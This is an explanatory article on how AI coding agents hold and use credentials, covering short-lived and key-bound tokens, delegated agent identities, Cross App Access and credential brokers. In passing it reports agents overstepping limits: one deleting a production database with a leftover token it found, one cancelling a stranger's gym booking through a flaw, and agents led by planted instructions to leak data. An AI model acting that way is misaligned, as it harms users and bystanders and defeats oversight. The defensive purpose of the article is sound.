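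A person or a classifier still has to judge intent, and either will sometimes be wrong. The March auto mode classifier mistakenly blocked only 0.4% of 10,000 ordinary actions, but it missed 17% of unwanted ones. The harm from a miss depends on the agent's permissions. An agent that misreads its instructions will produce a bad summary if its token only lets it read issues, but it can destroy a company's database if it has access to production.

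The design principles that NIST published in October 2026 also separate what an agent is permitted to do from what it decides to try, according to Biometric Update's *NIST sets 10 principles for AI agent identity and authorization*. NIST considers that "guardrails alone are insufficient", and concedes that today's standards and technology do not satisfy all ten principles.

For the failing build, a developer can separate these jobs with existing GitHub features. A token limited to one repository lets the agent push its repair to a new branch and open a pull request, while a branch protection rule stops it from changing the production branch directly. These features don't assess whether the repair is good, so the developer does that when reviewing the pull request, before the change reaches a customer.

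## Short-lived tokens and tokens tied to one machine

A token with narrow permissions limits what a thief can do, but it may still work for a year and from any computer. A short-lived token stops working for everyone, including its owner, within minutes or hours. A sender-constrained token works only with a secret key held by the program that obtained it, so someone who copies the token without the key can't use it, even if it lasts for months.

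| | Works for anyone who has it | Works only with the program's key |
|---|---|---|
| **Lasts for months** | A personal access token with no expiry date | A refresh token tied to a key on the laptop |
| **Lasts for minutes or hours** | A GitHub App installation token | An access token tied to the same key |

Replacing pasted tokens with an OAuth sign-in doesn't guarantee that the new tokens will be short-lived or tied to one machine. The token stolen at Nx came from such a sign-in and still worked for a thief four days later.

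### Signing in through OAuth, step by step

An agent's application on a laptop is what OAuth calls a public client, a program with no password of its own to prove which program it is. The Model Context Protocol (2025) sets out how such a program signs in to a remote MCP server:

1. The application sends the server a request without a token, and the server refuses it.
2. The application generates a random string, the code verifier, and computes a second string from it, the code challenge. Anyone who has the verifier can compute the challenge, but nobody can work back from the challenge to the verifier.
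3. The application opens the developer's browser at the sign-in page and includes the challenge in the address.
4. The developer signs in and approves the access.
5. The sign-in page sends the browser back to the application with a short authorization code.
6. The application sends the code and the verifier directly to the service, which checks that the verifier matches the challenge.
7. The service returns an access token and often a refresh token.
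8. The application repeats its original request, this time with the access token.

The developer doesn't have to copy a token by hand. The code passes through the browser and may end up in a log, but another program that finds it can't exchange it for a token without the verifier. In the July 2026 revision of the Model Context Protocol (2026), an authorization server handles the sign-in and issues the tokens. This server may be separate from the MCP server and must follow OAuth 2.1, a consolidated version of the OAuth standard.

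### The refresh token can be the new long-lived secret

The access token that Claude Code or Cursor receives in this way might last 15 minutes, according to Arcade, which makes tools for connecting agents to services. A developer who had to sign in that often would soon go back to a pasted token, so the application sends the refresh token to the authorization server and gets a new access token without opening the browser.

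To keep working after a restart, the application has to store the refresh token, and on a laptop it may store it in another file. If the token lasts six months and works for anyone who has it, a thief who copies it can keep obtaining access tokens until it expires. The laptop then holds much the same kind of secret as before. A Model Context Protocol proposal on refresh tokens describes this risk and limits its advice to applications that can store the tokens securely.

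Agents also give applications more reason to ask for refresh tokens, because a long task can outlast several access tokens. The Agentic AI Foundation says this is why the July 2026 revision documents how to request them. An agent may still hold a working refresh token after the task ends.

A refresh token does have advantages over a pasted one. The application sends it only to the authorization server, so it passes through fewer systems than a token sent with every request. Galluzzo and Regenscheid (2025) also point out in *Protecting Tokens and Assertions from Forgery, Theft, and Misuse*, a draft of NIST's guidance for US federal agencies, that a provider can cut off access at the next renewal without having to make every access token revocable.

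### Rotation and reuse detection

A service can also use renewals to detect theft. With rotation, each refresh token works only once, and the service issues a new one with every access token. *Best Current Practice for OAuth 2.0 Security*, published by the internet standards body IETF, recommends this method. According to WorkOS, which sells sign-in software, refresh tokens for public clients must either rotate or be sender-constrained.

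Suppose malware copies a refresh token, R1, from a laptop. If the thief uses it first, the service cancels R1 and issues the thief a new token, R2. When the developer's agent later presents R1, the service detects that it has already been used. It can't determine which of the two is the thief, so it cancels R2 as well, and the developer has to sign in again. If the agent renews first, the thief's attempt to use R1 triggers the same response.

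The alarm goes off only if both the developer and the thief use the token. If the developer discovers the malware and wipes the laptop without revoking the agent's access, the laptop may never present R1 again. The thief can then stay signed in by exchanging each refresh token for the next until the service's overall time limit, if it has one.

Rotation can also raise false alarms. If the service's reply gets lost on the network, the application may try the old token again. Two agent sessions that share one stored token may do the same. In either case, the developer has to sign in again even though nobody has stolen anything.

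### What a shorter lifetime gains

A thief who steals a token at a random moment gets, on average, half its lifetime. For a one-year token that is about six months, and for a one-hour token about 30 minutes. For a token with lifetime *L*, the chance that it still works at time *t* after the theft is

*1 − t/L*, as long as *t* is less than *L*

The table applies this to three delays from the thefts described earlier: 74 seconds before the first misuse at Nx, about two hours at Trigger.dev, and four days before the later misuse at Nx.

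| Lifetime | Average time left | Still works after 74 seconds | After 2 hours | After 4 days |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 6 months | Over 99.9% | Over 99.9% | 99% |
| 4 months | 2 months | Over 99.9% | 99.9% | 97% |
| 1 hour | 30 minutes | 98% | 0% | 0% |
| 5 minutes | 2.5 minutes | 75% | 0% | 0% |

Shortening a token's life from a year to an hour cuts the average time left when it is stolen by a factor of nearly 9,000, but it reduces the damage by far less. A one-hour token will nearly always still work if malware uses it immediately. On average it will have thirty minutes left, which is a long time for a program. The attacker at Trigger.dev did the damage in about ten minutes, and copying a company's most valuable repository may take less. If the token permits it, the thief can also use that time to create access that outlasts the token, for example by adding a login key to the account.

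A short lifetime works much better against thieves who don't use the token right away. Someone who buys a stolen token a week later, or finds one in an old backup or saved conversation, can't use it because it has expired. Expiry also limits the damage when the owner never learns of the leak.

A short token lifetime also helps with revocation. Many services accept a signed token after checking the issuer's signature, without asking the issuer whether the token is still valid. This is fast, but the service may keep accepting a token after the issuer has cancelled it. Jadhav (2026), in *NIST and CISA finalize token security guidance for federal cloud systems*, reports that such tokens cannot always be revoked system-wide. If a token lasts one hour, a service can accept it for at most an hour after it is cancelled.

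Over an eight-hour day, an agent has to renew five-minute tokens 96 times, compared with eight times for one-hour tokens. Each renewal fails if the authorization server is unavailable, and with rotation, each can also trigger a false alarm. Shortening the lifetime from an hour to five minutes lowers the chance that 74-second malware succeeds from 98% to 75%, a modest gain against the fastest attacks.

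### A signed proof with every request

Another defence against theft is to tie the token to a key, so that a copied token is useless on its own. Fett, Campbell and colleagues (2023), in *OAuth 2.0 Demonstrating Proof of Possession (DPoP)* (RFC 9449), define the standard way to do this in OAuth. They think programs installed on a user's device are well placed to benefit because they often have protected storage for keys.

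The program first creates a pair of keys. It uses the private key to make signatures and keeps it secret, while anyone can use the public key to check them. When the program exchanges its authorization code for tokens, it attaches a signed statement containing the public key, and the service ties the tokens to that key. After that, every request needs both the token and a new signed proof. For a request to list a repository's issues at an imaginary code host, the content of the proof might be:

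```json
{
  "jti": "e7Qm2-unique-id",
  "htm": "GET",
  "htu": "https://api.example.com/repos/example-org/shop/issues",
  "iat": 1796464800,
  "ath": "HASH_OF_THE_ACCESS_TOKEN"
}
```

The fields are a unique identifier, the type of request, the address, the time and a fingerprint of the access token. The service checks the signature, compares each field with the request, and confirms that the key is the one it tied the token to. It should accept a proof only within seconds or minutes of its creation, and it can store the identifiers so that no proof is used twice.

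Because the proof names one address, it also protects against a malicious server that receives the token. An agent may send tokens to a dozen remote servers, and any of them could try an ordinary bearer token at other services. To reuse a tied token, the server would need a proof for the new address, which it can't sign.

The proof does not cover the request body, which Fett and colleagues rely on the encrypted connection to protect. A proof for opening a pull request therefore covers the request's address but not the code in the pull request.

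A service can also tie only the refresh token to the key and keep issuing ordinary access tokens. Only the authorization server has to change. This looks like a good compromise for a laptop, because the refresh token, which lasts for months, becomes useless on any other machine, and the access token, which still works for anyone who has it, expires soon.

### Where the program keeps the key

If the private key is in a file next to the token, malware can copy both, and the proof adds very little protection. The key needs to be stored where it can be used for signing but not copied. Many laptops have a suitable chip, such as a trusted platform module or a secure enclave. In the OpenID Foundation's *Response to NIST Request for Information* (6 March 2026), a group that studies threats to agents' identities recommends that agent software use this hardware by default.

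Malware still running on the laptop doesn't need to extract the key, because it can ask the chip for signatures just as the agent's application does. Fett and colleagues warn that their method no longer guarantees security once an attacker can run code where the program runs. The attacker can request new proofs while the program is online and use them with the token on the victim's machine or another one.

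An attacker can even collect proofs for later, because the program chooses the time written in each proof. Fett and colleagues describe a bank employee who signs future-dated proofs on an office computer and takes them home to avoid the bank's audit controls. A service can prevent this by requiring each proof to include a recent, unpredictable value that the service supplied. Without that protection, saved proofs work only until the access token expires, since nobody can sign the fingerprint of a token that doesn't exist yet. Fett and colleagues therefore advise services that don't supply such values to keep access tokens short-lived, even those tied to a key.

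The next table compares the protections, assuming that no refresh token lies next to the one-hour bearer token.

| What the attacker does | One-hour bearer token | Tied token, key in a file | Tied token, key in hardware |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finds the token in an old log or transcript | Almost always expired | Useless without the key | Useless without the key |
| Copies the laptop's files and leaves | Works for up to an hour | Works until it expires, because the thief has the key too | Useless without the key |
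| Keeps malware running on the laptop | Can take each new token | Can take each new token and the key | Can request signatures while the malware remains |

At Nx, a key stored in hardware might not have prevented the misuse in the first 74 seconds, when malware was running on the contributor's machine. It would have made the later use from different software much harder, because the new user would have needed access to the laptop's chip or proofs signed in advance.

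Browser sessions need similar protection, or a thief can take the cookies instead. Galluzzo and Regenscheid describe an emerging technology, device-bound session credentials, that ties a session to a key in the device's secure hardware.

### One hour, or a few minutes?

NIST (2026) published the final version of its token guidance, IR 8587, on 15 September. *CISA and NIST Issue Guidance to Protect Cloud Identity Tokens* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that the final version keeps the draft's recommended one-hour limit for access tokens, and covers signed tokens used by AI agents but leaves agents' wider risks to later guidelines.

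In the draft, Galluzzo and Regenscheid treat the hour as a starting point that organisations can adjust based on their other protections, including revocation, detection of unusual use, registered devices and proof of possession. They allow refresh tokens to last longer, but say that those used by a program without a person present should have extra controls, such as device registration and detection of compromise. An unprotected refresh token in an agent's settings folder would fall short of this advice even if every access token expired on time.

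The draft IR 8587 can do little to stop people from pasting tokens into files. It is voluntary guidance for federal agencies and their cloud providers, and it covers only signed tokens. GitHub looks up a personal access token in its own records, so a classic token with no expiry date probably falls outside the guidance.

The OpenID Foundation's group is stricter and wants tokens for most agent operations to expire "within minutes, not hours or days". It also wants developers to treat API keys as deprecated. Some of its members had seen companies store four-month tokens for agents in vaults, which are programs that keep secrets encrypted. A vault protects a token in storage, but a thief who gets one after it leaves the vault has two months on average to use it. The group gives no count of the companies that do this.

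The group also explains why API keys persist. Identity teams reported having only days to connect an agent to company systems, and reusing existing keys was quickest. In March 2026, most language model providers, including OpenAI and Anthropic, still required an API key for direct access to their models. A company that wanted to keep such keys away from its agents had to run an intermediary to hold them.

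### What services support

Some of the services developers use most already offer short-lived tokens, such as GitHub's App tokens, but the developer or the maker of the agent's application has to choose them over longer-lived ones.

Tokens tied to one machine are established in banking and at companies that specialise in sign-in. According to Semicolony's *DPoP*, a brief glossary entry, Auth0 and Okta support them alongside ordinary bearer tokens, and FAPI 2.0, a set of security rules for financial services, requires them for high-value uses. In March, the OpenID Foundation's group described a DPoP extension for MCP as still a draft.

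The service that receives a token has to check the proof, so a company doesn't get GitHub tokens tied to its laptops just by signing in to its applications through Okta. Fett and colleagues expect a service that doesn't support DPoP to accept a tied token as an ordinary one. This makes it easier to introduce DPoP gradually, but a thief can use the token at that service without the key.

Developers can check whether a particular service supports DPoP. An authorization server that supports it can include the field `dpop_signing_alg_values_supported` in its public metadata. The response that delivers an access token also includes the token's type, and if that type is "Bearer" rather than "DPoP", anyone who obtains the token can use it.

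### Mistakes and hostile instructions

According to NIST, methods such as DPoP can mitigate many cases of token theft. They do much less to prevent damage from an agent's own mistakes. The deletion at PocketOS took nine seconds, so a short-lived token issued for that session would have been valid throughout. A token tied to the machine would also have worked if the agent could use the matching key.

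A short lifetime could still have prevented that accident. Crane had created the token earlier for another purpose, so it would probably have expired before the agent found it. Short lifetimes protect against credentials left over from old jobs, but not against a mistake with the credential for the current job.

Neither a short lifetime nor tying the token to a key would have stopped the leak in the GitHub demonstration, because the agent sent every request itself and each would have carried a valid proof of the key. If an outsider tricked the agent into sending them a tied token, they couldn't use it without the key, but they could still tell the agent to make the requests.

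A valid proof shows that the sender could use the right key. If the developer's own tools and the agent share that key, the service still can't tell which of them made the request.

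## Giving the agent an identity of its own

Suppose a developer called Maya is working on a project alongside her coding agent, and at 15:04 one of them deletes a branch. If the agent uses Maya's personal access token, the service's log might read:

```
15:04  maya                     deleted branch "checkout-fix"
```

The entry would be the same if Maya had deleted the branch herself. If the agent has an identity of its own, the log can show both of them:

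```
15:04  coding-agent-7 for maya  deleted branch "checkout-fix"
```

*OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange* (RFC 8693) distinguishes impersonation from delegation. A program that impersonates a user has the user's rights within some limits, and the service can't tell the two apart. A program with delegated rights acts on the user's behalf but keeps its own identity. Even a token that covers only one repository for one hour may still make the agent indistinguishable from its user.

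An ordinary OAuth sign-in identifies the application the user approved, and the service may record it, but many separate agent sessions can run inside one application. FusionAuth, which makes sign-in software, points out that its method of registering AI applications identifies the vendor's software, not each user's agent session.

### What a shared identity costs

When an agent signs in with a person's credentials, the most obvious loss is attribution, because the logs record the agent's work as that person's. Members of the OpenID Foundation's threat-modelling group report that private equity firms have let AI assistants sign in to email and documents with a partner's credentials to research mergers. They also describe insurance companies whose AI agents decide claims while signed in as human adjusters. They don't name the companies or say how many there are.

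Crane knew that an agent had deleted the PocketOS database because he had the agent's session and could question it. An investigator with only the host's log would presumably have seen a valid request with the founder's token. NIST warns that running agents under a user's authority undermines non-repudiation, the ability to show who did something so that they can't credibly deny it. After a database was deleted, a developer could falsely blame the agent, or would struggle to prove their innocence if the agent had done it.

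A shared identity also makes a stolen account harder to spot. Security software often looks for unusual behaviour, such as someone who normally opens ten files a day opening a thousand. The OpenID group notes that such tools rely on each credential belonging to one actor with consistent habits. Once Maya's agent regularly reads thousands of files at night under her name, a thief doing the same may look normal. With separate identities, the software can track normal behaviour for Maya and her agent separately.

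The third problem is stopping the agent. If it signs in with Maya's password or browser session, an administrator may have to suspend her account, which locks her out too. If the agent has a personal access token that nothing else uses, Maya can revoke just that token. But she has to know which token it is, and the agent may still have access through her login to GitHub's command-line tool. The OpenID group wants companies to be able to revoke an agent's identity immediately without affecting its user or any other agent.

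### Putting two names in one token

Token exchange is a way to trade one token for another that suits a particular service. With delegation, it works like this:

1. Maya signs in, and the agent's application receives a token that represents her, the subject token.
2. The agent has a credential that represents the agent itself, the actor token.
3. The application sends both to the authorization server, along with the service it wants to use and the scopes it wants.
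4. The authorization server checks both tokens, applies its own rules and issues a new token for that service.

Decoded, the new token might contain:

```json
{
  "iss": "https://login.example.com",
  "aud": "https://api.codehost.example",
  "sub": "maya@example.com",
  "act": { "sub": "coding-agent-7" },
  "scope": "code:read code:write",
  "exp": 1796468400
}
```

The `iss` field identifies the issuer, and `aud` identifies the service that should accept the token. The `sub` (subject) field identifies the user, and `act` (actor) identifies the agent. The other two fields give the scopes and the expiry time.

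If the application sends only Maya's token, the result can only be impersonation. Even if it sends both her token and the agent's, the authorization server decides whether the new token will identify the agent. Maya's original token can also carry a `may_act` field that specifies who may act for her, so the authorization server can refuse a different program that tries to use her token.

When an agent passes work to a sub-agent, another token exchange can record the earlier agent inside the new token's `act` field, so investigators can trace the chain. But Jones and colleagues require services to base access decisions only on the token's main fields and the current actor, and to treat earlier actors as information. A service therefore can't reject a request because an untrusted agent appears earlier in the chain. The authorization server has to make that decision when it issues the token.

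The exchange doesn't link the two tokens permanently, so cancelling Maya's original token won't necessarily cancel the new one. Giving the new token a short lifetime limits the problem, and one example token in the standard lasts a minute.

Services may also record delegation in different ways. *OAuth Actor Profile for Delegation* (McGuinness, 2026) proposes a common format because existing standards don't describe the actor consistently across token types.

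### Whose permissions apply

Maya and her agent may have different permissions, so somebody has to decide how to combine them. The safest rule is to allow only what all three of these permit:

*allowed = user's permissions ∩ agent's permissions ∩ this grant*

The symbol ∩ stands for intersection, the items that appear in every set. The grant is what Maya, or a policy acting for her, has approved for the current task. Suppose her agent also serves other teams and she asks it to repair the shop's checkout page:

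| Operation | Maya may | The agent may | The grant covers it | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Change code in `shop` | Yes | Yes | Yes | Allowed |
| Change code in `website` | Yes | Yes | No | Refused |
| Delete the production database | Yes | No | Yes, by mistake | Refused |
| Read code in `payroll` | No | Yes | Yes, by mistake | Refused |

The check on Maya's permissions stops her from using the agent to read the payroll code, which would make the agent a confused deputy. Without the check on the agent's own permissions, a careless grant would give it Maya's power to delete the database.

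Naming both parties in a token doesn't apply this rule. Jones and colleagues define the fields but leave the policy to the authorization server, and the OpenID group lists the lack of clear rules for combining permissions as a gap in current frameworks. The issuer therefore has to calculate the intersection of the two parties' permissions. If it copies the requested scopes into the token without checking them, the token will look properly delegated but still allow too much. FusionAuth 1.70, released in October 2026, lets the issuer narrow the permissions by policy and logs every attempted exchange.

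A single token also can't always express the correct intersection, because under the standard, a request for several scopes at several services counts as a request for every scope at every service. Suppose Maya's agent should be able to read and write at the code host but only read at the issue tracker. One token listing both scopes and both services would also let it write to the tracker, so the agent needs a separate token for each service.

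The rule gets harder to apply when an agent works for a group. The OpenID group gives the example of an agent in a Slack channel whose twelve members have different permissions. If the agent may do only what all twelve may do, one guest with very little access can make it nearly useless. If it may do anything that any member may do, the guest can ask it for things that only the most senior member should see. OAuth has no standard way to represent either choice.

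### Connecting through the company's sign-in

In most companies, employees sign in to applications through an identity provider, such as Okta or Microsoft Entra ID. But the identity provider usually has no record of an agent's connections. In SC Media's *No more blind trust*, Okta's Aaron Parecki explains that the provider's logs show the employee signing in to an application but not the application then giving an agent a token. An administrator would have to check each application separately for these tokens, and most applications don't provide a way to do that.

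Parecki, McGuinness and Campbell (2026), in *Identity Assertion JWT Authorization Grant*, propose routing the connection through the identity provider. The method is better known as Cross App Access. If Maya's agent needs the company's issue tracker, it works as follows:

1. Maya signs in to the agent's application through the identity provider, which gives the application a signed statement of who she is.
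2. The application returns the statement to the identity provider and asks for access to the tracker.
3. The identity provider checks the company's policy. If the policy allows the connection, it issues a signed grant addressed to the tracker's authorization server.
4. The tracker's authorization server, which already trusts this identity provider for sign-in, checks the grant and applies its own rules.
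5. If it accepts the grant, it issues an access token, and the application uses that token at the tracker.

Maya doesn't have to paste a token or approve a separate connection. The company decides centrally which connections to allow. The tracker still controls its own tokens and can give the agent less access than requested in the grant.

The grant contains Maya's identifier, the application's identifier and an expiry time, and may list scopes. In the draft's example, it lasts 1,000 seconds, or about 17 minutes. The `act` field is optional, and the example doesn't include it. With Cross App Access, the tracker can therefore identify which application is connecting on Maya's behalf, but the agent doesn't get a separate identity. Okta's own product goes further by letting a company register an agent as a principal, with its own entry in the company's directory, according to Okta's support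 documentation.

Okta introduced the method in June 2025, and the Model Context Protocol (MCP) incorporated it that November. It became a stable extension of the protocol in June 2026 under a third name, Enterprise-Managed Authorization. According to the MCP announcement, administrators approve MCP servers once, and the servers connect automatically when an employee first signs in, with access based on their groups and roles.

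This is convenient and may reduce the temptation to paste in a token. It also means an agent can start with access to every service that suits Maya's job, when her current task may need only one. If those services include private messages, a tracker that strangers can write to and a way to publish, the agent has the combination that made the GitHub leak possible. Administrators can approve fewer servers, but they set policy for a role and can't foresee each task.

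### Who supports it in late 2026

Cross App Access works only if the agent's application, the service and the identity provider all support it. Okta (2026) named more than 25 early adopters in June, and its August announcement lists the integrations that customers can set up without custom work.

| | Announced support | Limits |
|---|---|---|
| Agents' applications | Claude Code, VS Code, Cursor, Docker | Claude is the only one of these on the August list |
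| Services | Slack, Linear, Figma, Supabase, Datadog, Notion, Atlassian | GitHub is on neither list |
| Identity providers | Okta, Ping, Descope, Oracle | Keycloak's support is experimental |

GitHub's absence matters a great deal for coding agents. SC Media's *Okta*, a report from Okta's September conference, describes a demonstration in which Claude Code connected to GitHub, Atlassian and Slack after a single sign-in. The connection appears possible in some form, but a developer should check that it is available before relying on it.

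Even a supported service may not work with every identity provider. Atlassian introduced its support as a private beta, with instructions only for Okta. A request on its issue tracker, *Add Microsoft Entra ID Supportability for Enterprise Managed Authentication (XAA)*, says nobody had formally tested the connection with Microsoft's identity provider, so customers couldn't confirm that it worked.

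The open-source option was also incomplete in September. Agentic AI Foundation's *Implementing Enterprise-Managed MCP Authorization in Keycloak* reports that Keycloak, a free identity system, had an experimental feature for accepting these grants, but that the code for issuing them was still under review. The Keycloak project advised against using the feature in production.

In November, Okta began accepting agents registered with other identity providers that support the method. FinWave Japan's *Okta、「Okta for AI Agents」で他社IdPの標準対応を本日から提供* (2026) reports that Okta checks the other provider's token, issues a short-lived one with narrower permissions, and logs both the employee and the agent. Administrators can also use a kill switch to stop an agent from gaining new access. A token it already holds may presumably keep working until it expires.

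SC Media describes adoption as slow. Most of the evidence is vendors' lists of partners, which don't show how many companies use the method. The specification was still a draft in May. A company that uses Okta, Claude Code and Linear may already be able to remove some pasted tokens this way, but a freelancer with no company identity provider can't use the method.

### Why a laptop is harder to vouch for than a server

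Before an issuer names an agent in a token, it needs some assurance that the request comes from that agent. Companies already verify the identity of workloads, the programs that run on their servers. SPIFFE, the Secure Production Identity Framework for Everyone, gives each workload a cryptographic identity. The NIST concept paper *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (Booth, Fisher and colleagues, 2026) lists SPIFFE as one way to identify agents.

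On a server, the company can check facts that the program doesn't control, such as which machine it runs on and which system started it. If these match the company's records, software such as SPIRE, an implementation of SPIFFE, issues the program's identity, so nobody has to copy a long-lived secret into a file. WIMSE (Workload Identity in Multi-System Environments) is an emerging standard that builds on this work for programs whose requests pass through several systems.

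A laptop offers fewer independent facts to check. Maya can install or alter programs, and her agent usually runs under her account, like every other program she starts. Malware running under the same account may be able to read the agent's credentials or start its own copy of the agent. Even a key in the laptop's hardware may show only which machine sent a request.

The issuer also can't easily check which application is making the request. Jones and colleagues warn that if an authorization server doesn't authenticate the application, anyone with a stolen token can exchange it for others. An application on a laptop is a public client, so it usually can't authenticate itself. Microsoft's *Agent Identities, Blueprints, and Users* (2026) states that agent identities in Entra can't be public clients.

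There is no agreement on what an agent's identity should cover. The OpenID group distinguishes the software, the running copy, the instructions and context the agent works with, the holder of the credential, and the person the agent acts for. Two agents with the same software and model can behave very differently if their instructions differ. There is also no agreement on whether an agent keeps its identity after an update.

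The group nevertheless recommends that local agents use workload identities and get short-lived tokens through a company service instead of reusing the developer's sessions. This will be easier if the agent runs in a sandbox or on a remote machine that the company manages, because the company can then check the agent's environment.

### A separate service account

A company can also let an agent act as itself, through a service account that belongs to no employee. GitHub App installation tokens work this way. The company can make this choice separately for each server the agent uses, as Stevens (2026) does for one workplace agent in *Whose Authority Reaches the Tools?*. That agent makes one query on the employee's behalf and uses its own identity for a data warehouse, while a separate program sends email after approval.

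| | Acting as the user | Acting for the user | Using a service account |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the log shows | The user | The user and the agent | The account |
| What limits the agent | The token's share of the user's permissions | The permissions common to user, agent and grant | The account's permissions |
| When the employee leaves | Access should end, if the company cancels every token | Access should end, once existing tokens expire | The account keeps working |
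| Where it fits | Services that offer nothing better | Tasks that a person requests | Scheduled jobs with nobody present |

A service account suits a nightly job that checks packages for known vulnerabilities, because the job should keep running when the person who set it up changes teams. If the account can only read code and create issues, an agent using it may be much safer than one acting with a senior developer's permissions.

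When several people share an agent that has its own account, they can use it to reach data they aren't allowed to see. Suppose three developers can each open ten repositories, four that all three can open and six that the other two can't. An account that can handle all their requests needs access to 4 + 3 × 6 = 22 repositories, more than twice as many as any one developer has. Each developer can now ask the agent about 12 repositories that they aren't allowed to open. An outsider who gets instructions into something the agent reads can also ask about them.

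Accounts like this tend to gain permissions over time. FusionAuth says companies often gave service accounts full administrator rights because working out narrower ones was inconvenient. When scheduled jobs broke because an engineer had moved to another team, companies widened the accounts' permissions instead of fixing how they delegated access.

The company could have the agent check what each requester may see before using the shared account. But requests would still reach the service under that account, and the check would fail if the agent made a mistake or followed an outsider's instructions. When a person requests the work, delegation is usually better, because the service or issuer can apply that person's limits itself.

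### Identity is not authority

In its August 2026 post, NIST wants organisations to treat agents as "first-class entities" with their own identifiers, credentials and permissions, tied to the user or system that operates them. It considers OAuth and SPIFFE good enough to start with inside companies. Consumer services are harder because they don't control the agent and may be unable to tell it from a person who has shared a password. NIST concludes that people will keep sharing credentials unless the secure method is also easy.

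The OpenID group is more emphatic, describing its call for "distinct identities, not borrowed credentials" as its most important recommendation. It wants every log entry to identify both the agent and the person or organisation it acts for. Neither NIST nor the group offers data showing that companies with separate agent identities have fewer incidents. They rely on practitioners' experience and on the fact that investigators can't distinguish an agent's actions from its user's if the log doesn't record the difference.

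One reader answered NIST's post with an objection titled "Identity Is Not Authority". Even after a system has identified an agent, it still has to check whether that agent may take a particular action.

FusionAuth retells a case from ABC News in Australia that supports the objection. A man fourth on the waiting list for a gym class asked his AI assistant to move him to the top. The assistant found that the booking service didn't check whose place a user was cancelling, and it cancelled the place of the person who was first. It then told him it couldn't undo the cancellation. A log that named both the man and his assistant in every entry would have helped the gym work out what had happened, but the other member would still have lost the place.

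Separate identities alone wouldn't have stopped the GitHub leak either. The token could have correctly identified the account's owner as the subject and Claude Desktop as the actor, but it wouldn't have identified the stranger who wrote the instructions. FusionAuth's software can also record the purpose that the requesting program gives for an exchange, but an agent following a stranger's instructions may give a misleading one.

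The objection shows that identity isn't enough, but some useful limits on authority depend on it. A company may want to let its engineers, but not their agents, delete production volumes. A service can apply that rule only if it can tell an engineer from an agent. The company can then also give an agent far fewer permissions than its user, which limits what a thief could do with the agent's token.

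Such a rule wouldn't have helped at PocketOS, because the agent used the founder's token and the host would have treated it as the founder. A separate identity restrains an agent only if the agent can't access its user's credentials.

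## Keeping the secret out of the agent's reach

An agent that never receives a token can't write it into a log or send it to a stranger. The agent still has to use the service that the token opens, so another program has to hold the token and supply it when it's needed.

### Vaults, brokers and gateways

The main ways to do this differ in when the program supplies the token and what it checks first. Vendors don't name these methods consistently.

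| | Vault | Credential broker | Gateway |
|---|---|---|---|
| When it supplies the token | Once, when a program starts | With each request | With each request that its policy allows |
| Who receives the token | The program that asked for it | Only the service | Only the service |
| What it checks | Whether the program may have the token | Where the request is going | Where the request is going and what it would do |

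With the MCP Secret Wrapper, which Astrix released with its survey of MCP servers, a developer moves the token from the configuration file to Amazon's vault, AWS Secrets Manager. When the MCP server starts, the wrapper fetches the token and passes it to the server in an environment variable. The running server therefore still holds the token in plain text, so Skverer's claim that this leaves no exposed secrets on the machine is true only of the configuration file. Docker's *Credentials*, part of the documentation for its agent sandboxes, warns that other programs running as the same user can see the environment variables in a developer's shell, and an agent with a command line is one of those programs.

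The wrapper also has to prove to the vault that it is allowed to have the token. On a laptop it would probably use the developer's saved Amazon login, which the agent could also use to fetch the token itself. OpenAI's *Sandbox security* warns that any stored secret placed in an agent's environment is still exposed to the code the agent writes, and recommends a broker where possible.

Like a keychain, a vault keeps the token out of backups and uploaded project folders. Skverer concedes that it doesn't reduce the token's permissions or make it expire sooner, though a company can have the vault replace tokens on a schedule.

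### One request through a broker

Docker runs each agent in a sandbox, a closed environment that limits which files, programs and network addresses the agent can reach. The broker runs outside the sandbox, on the developer's machine. The developer stores a GitHub token once, and Docker keeps it in the operating system's keychain. Inside the sandbox, the variable that normally holds the token contains a placeholder such as `proxy-managed`. If the agent needs the open issues in a repository, the request works like this:

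1. The agent runs a command that reads the variable and sends GitHub a request containing the placeholder.
2. The request goes to the broker.
3. The broker checks the destination. It finds `api.github.com` on its list of addresses for the GitHub token.
4. The broker takes the real token from the keychain and overwrites the placeholder.
5. GitHub returns the issues, and the broker passes them to the agent.

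The authentication line changes on the way:

```
Leaves the sandbox:  Authorization: Bearer proxy-managed
Reaches GitHub:      Authorization: Bearer ghp_DUMMY_TOKEN_NOT_REAL
```

If a hostile instruction makes the agent send the variable to a stranger's website, the stranger receives only the placeholder. The placeholder is there mainly because some programs won't work with an empty variable. In a tutorial by ZenML, a software company, the agent sends its request without a credential and the broker adds one.

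Encryption makes the broker's job harder, because a request to GitHub normally travels through a connection that a program in between can't read or change. Anthropic's *Securely deploying AI agents* describes two solutions. The broker can decrypt the traffic, add the token and encrypt it again, if the agent's environment trusts the broker's certificate. Or the agent can call a tool, such as an MCP server, that passes the job to a service outside the sandbox, and that service makes the authenticated request. The second solution needs no decryption, but somebody has to build a tool for each service the agent uses.

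Amazon's cloud needs even more work, because customers sign each request with their secret key instead of sending it, and a signature made with a placeholder is invalid. According to Anthropic, Claude Code's own broker therefore signs these requests again with the real key, but it can't do this for some kinds of request, including streaming uploads.

In *API Secrets Should Never Become Tokens in the LLM's Vocabulary* (2026), Kenney, Ahmadi and colleagues tested a broker made by their employer, Corvic AI. They ran code in its sandbox and searched for a GitHub token in the environment variables, 12 common locations for credential files, and the request the code had prepared. They found none, yet GitHub accepted the request and identified the account. They also sent requests to three websites that repeat back whatever they receive, and none showed a token.

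All 16 security checks gave the expected result, but one connection didn't work. The broker put the key for an economic data service in a header, while the service required it in the web address. Nothing leaked, but the failure shows that a broker must be set up to send each credential in the way the service accepts. Sixteen checks by the product's maker are weak evidence about brokers in general, and the tests didn't cover an allowed service that an attacker had taken over.

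A broker could also leak a token to an allowed address. An experimental Docker option replaces a placeholder with the real token wherever it appears in a request to the chosen address. If an outsider persuaded the agent to post the placeholder in a public comment there, the comment would presumably expose the real token. A broker that changes only the authentication header avoids this.

### Why the broker has to run somewhere else

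If the broker runs under the same account as the agent, the agent can open the broker's files and may be able to read its memory. GitHub's local MCP server, which adds its token to requests much as a broker does, has this weakness.

Vyskočil, Pöschel and Knüpfer (2026) point out in *Concepts for Securing Agentic AI Coding and the Terok Environment* that an agent's software needs a key to reach its language model, so the key has to stay hidden even from the program that uses it. They conclude that no such secret can be anywhere inside the container or virtual machine where the agent moves freely.

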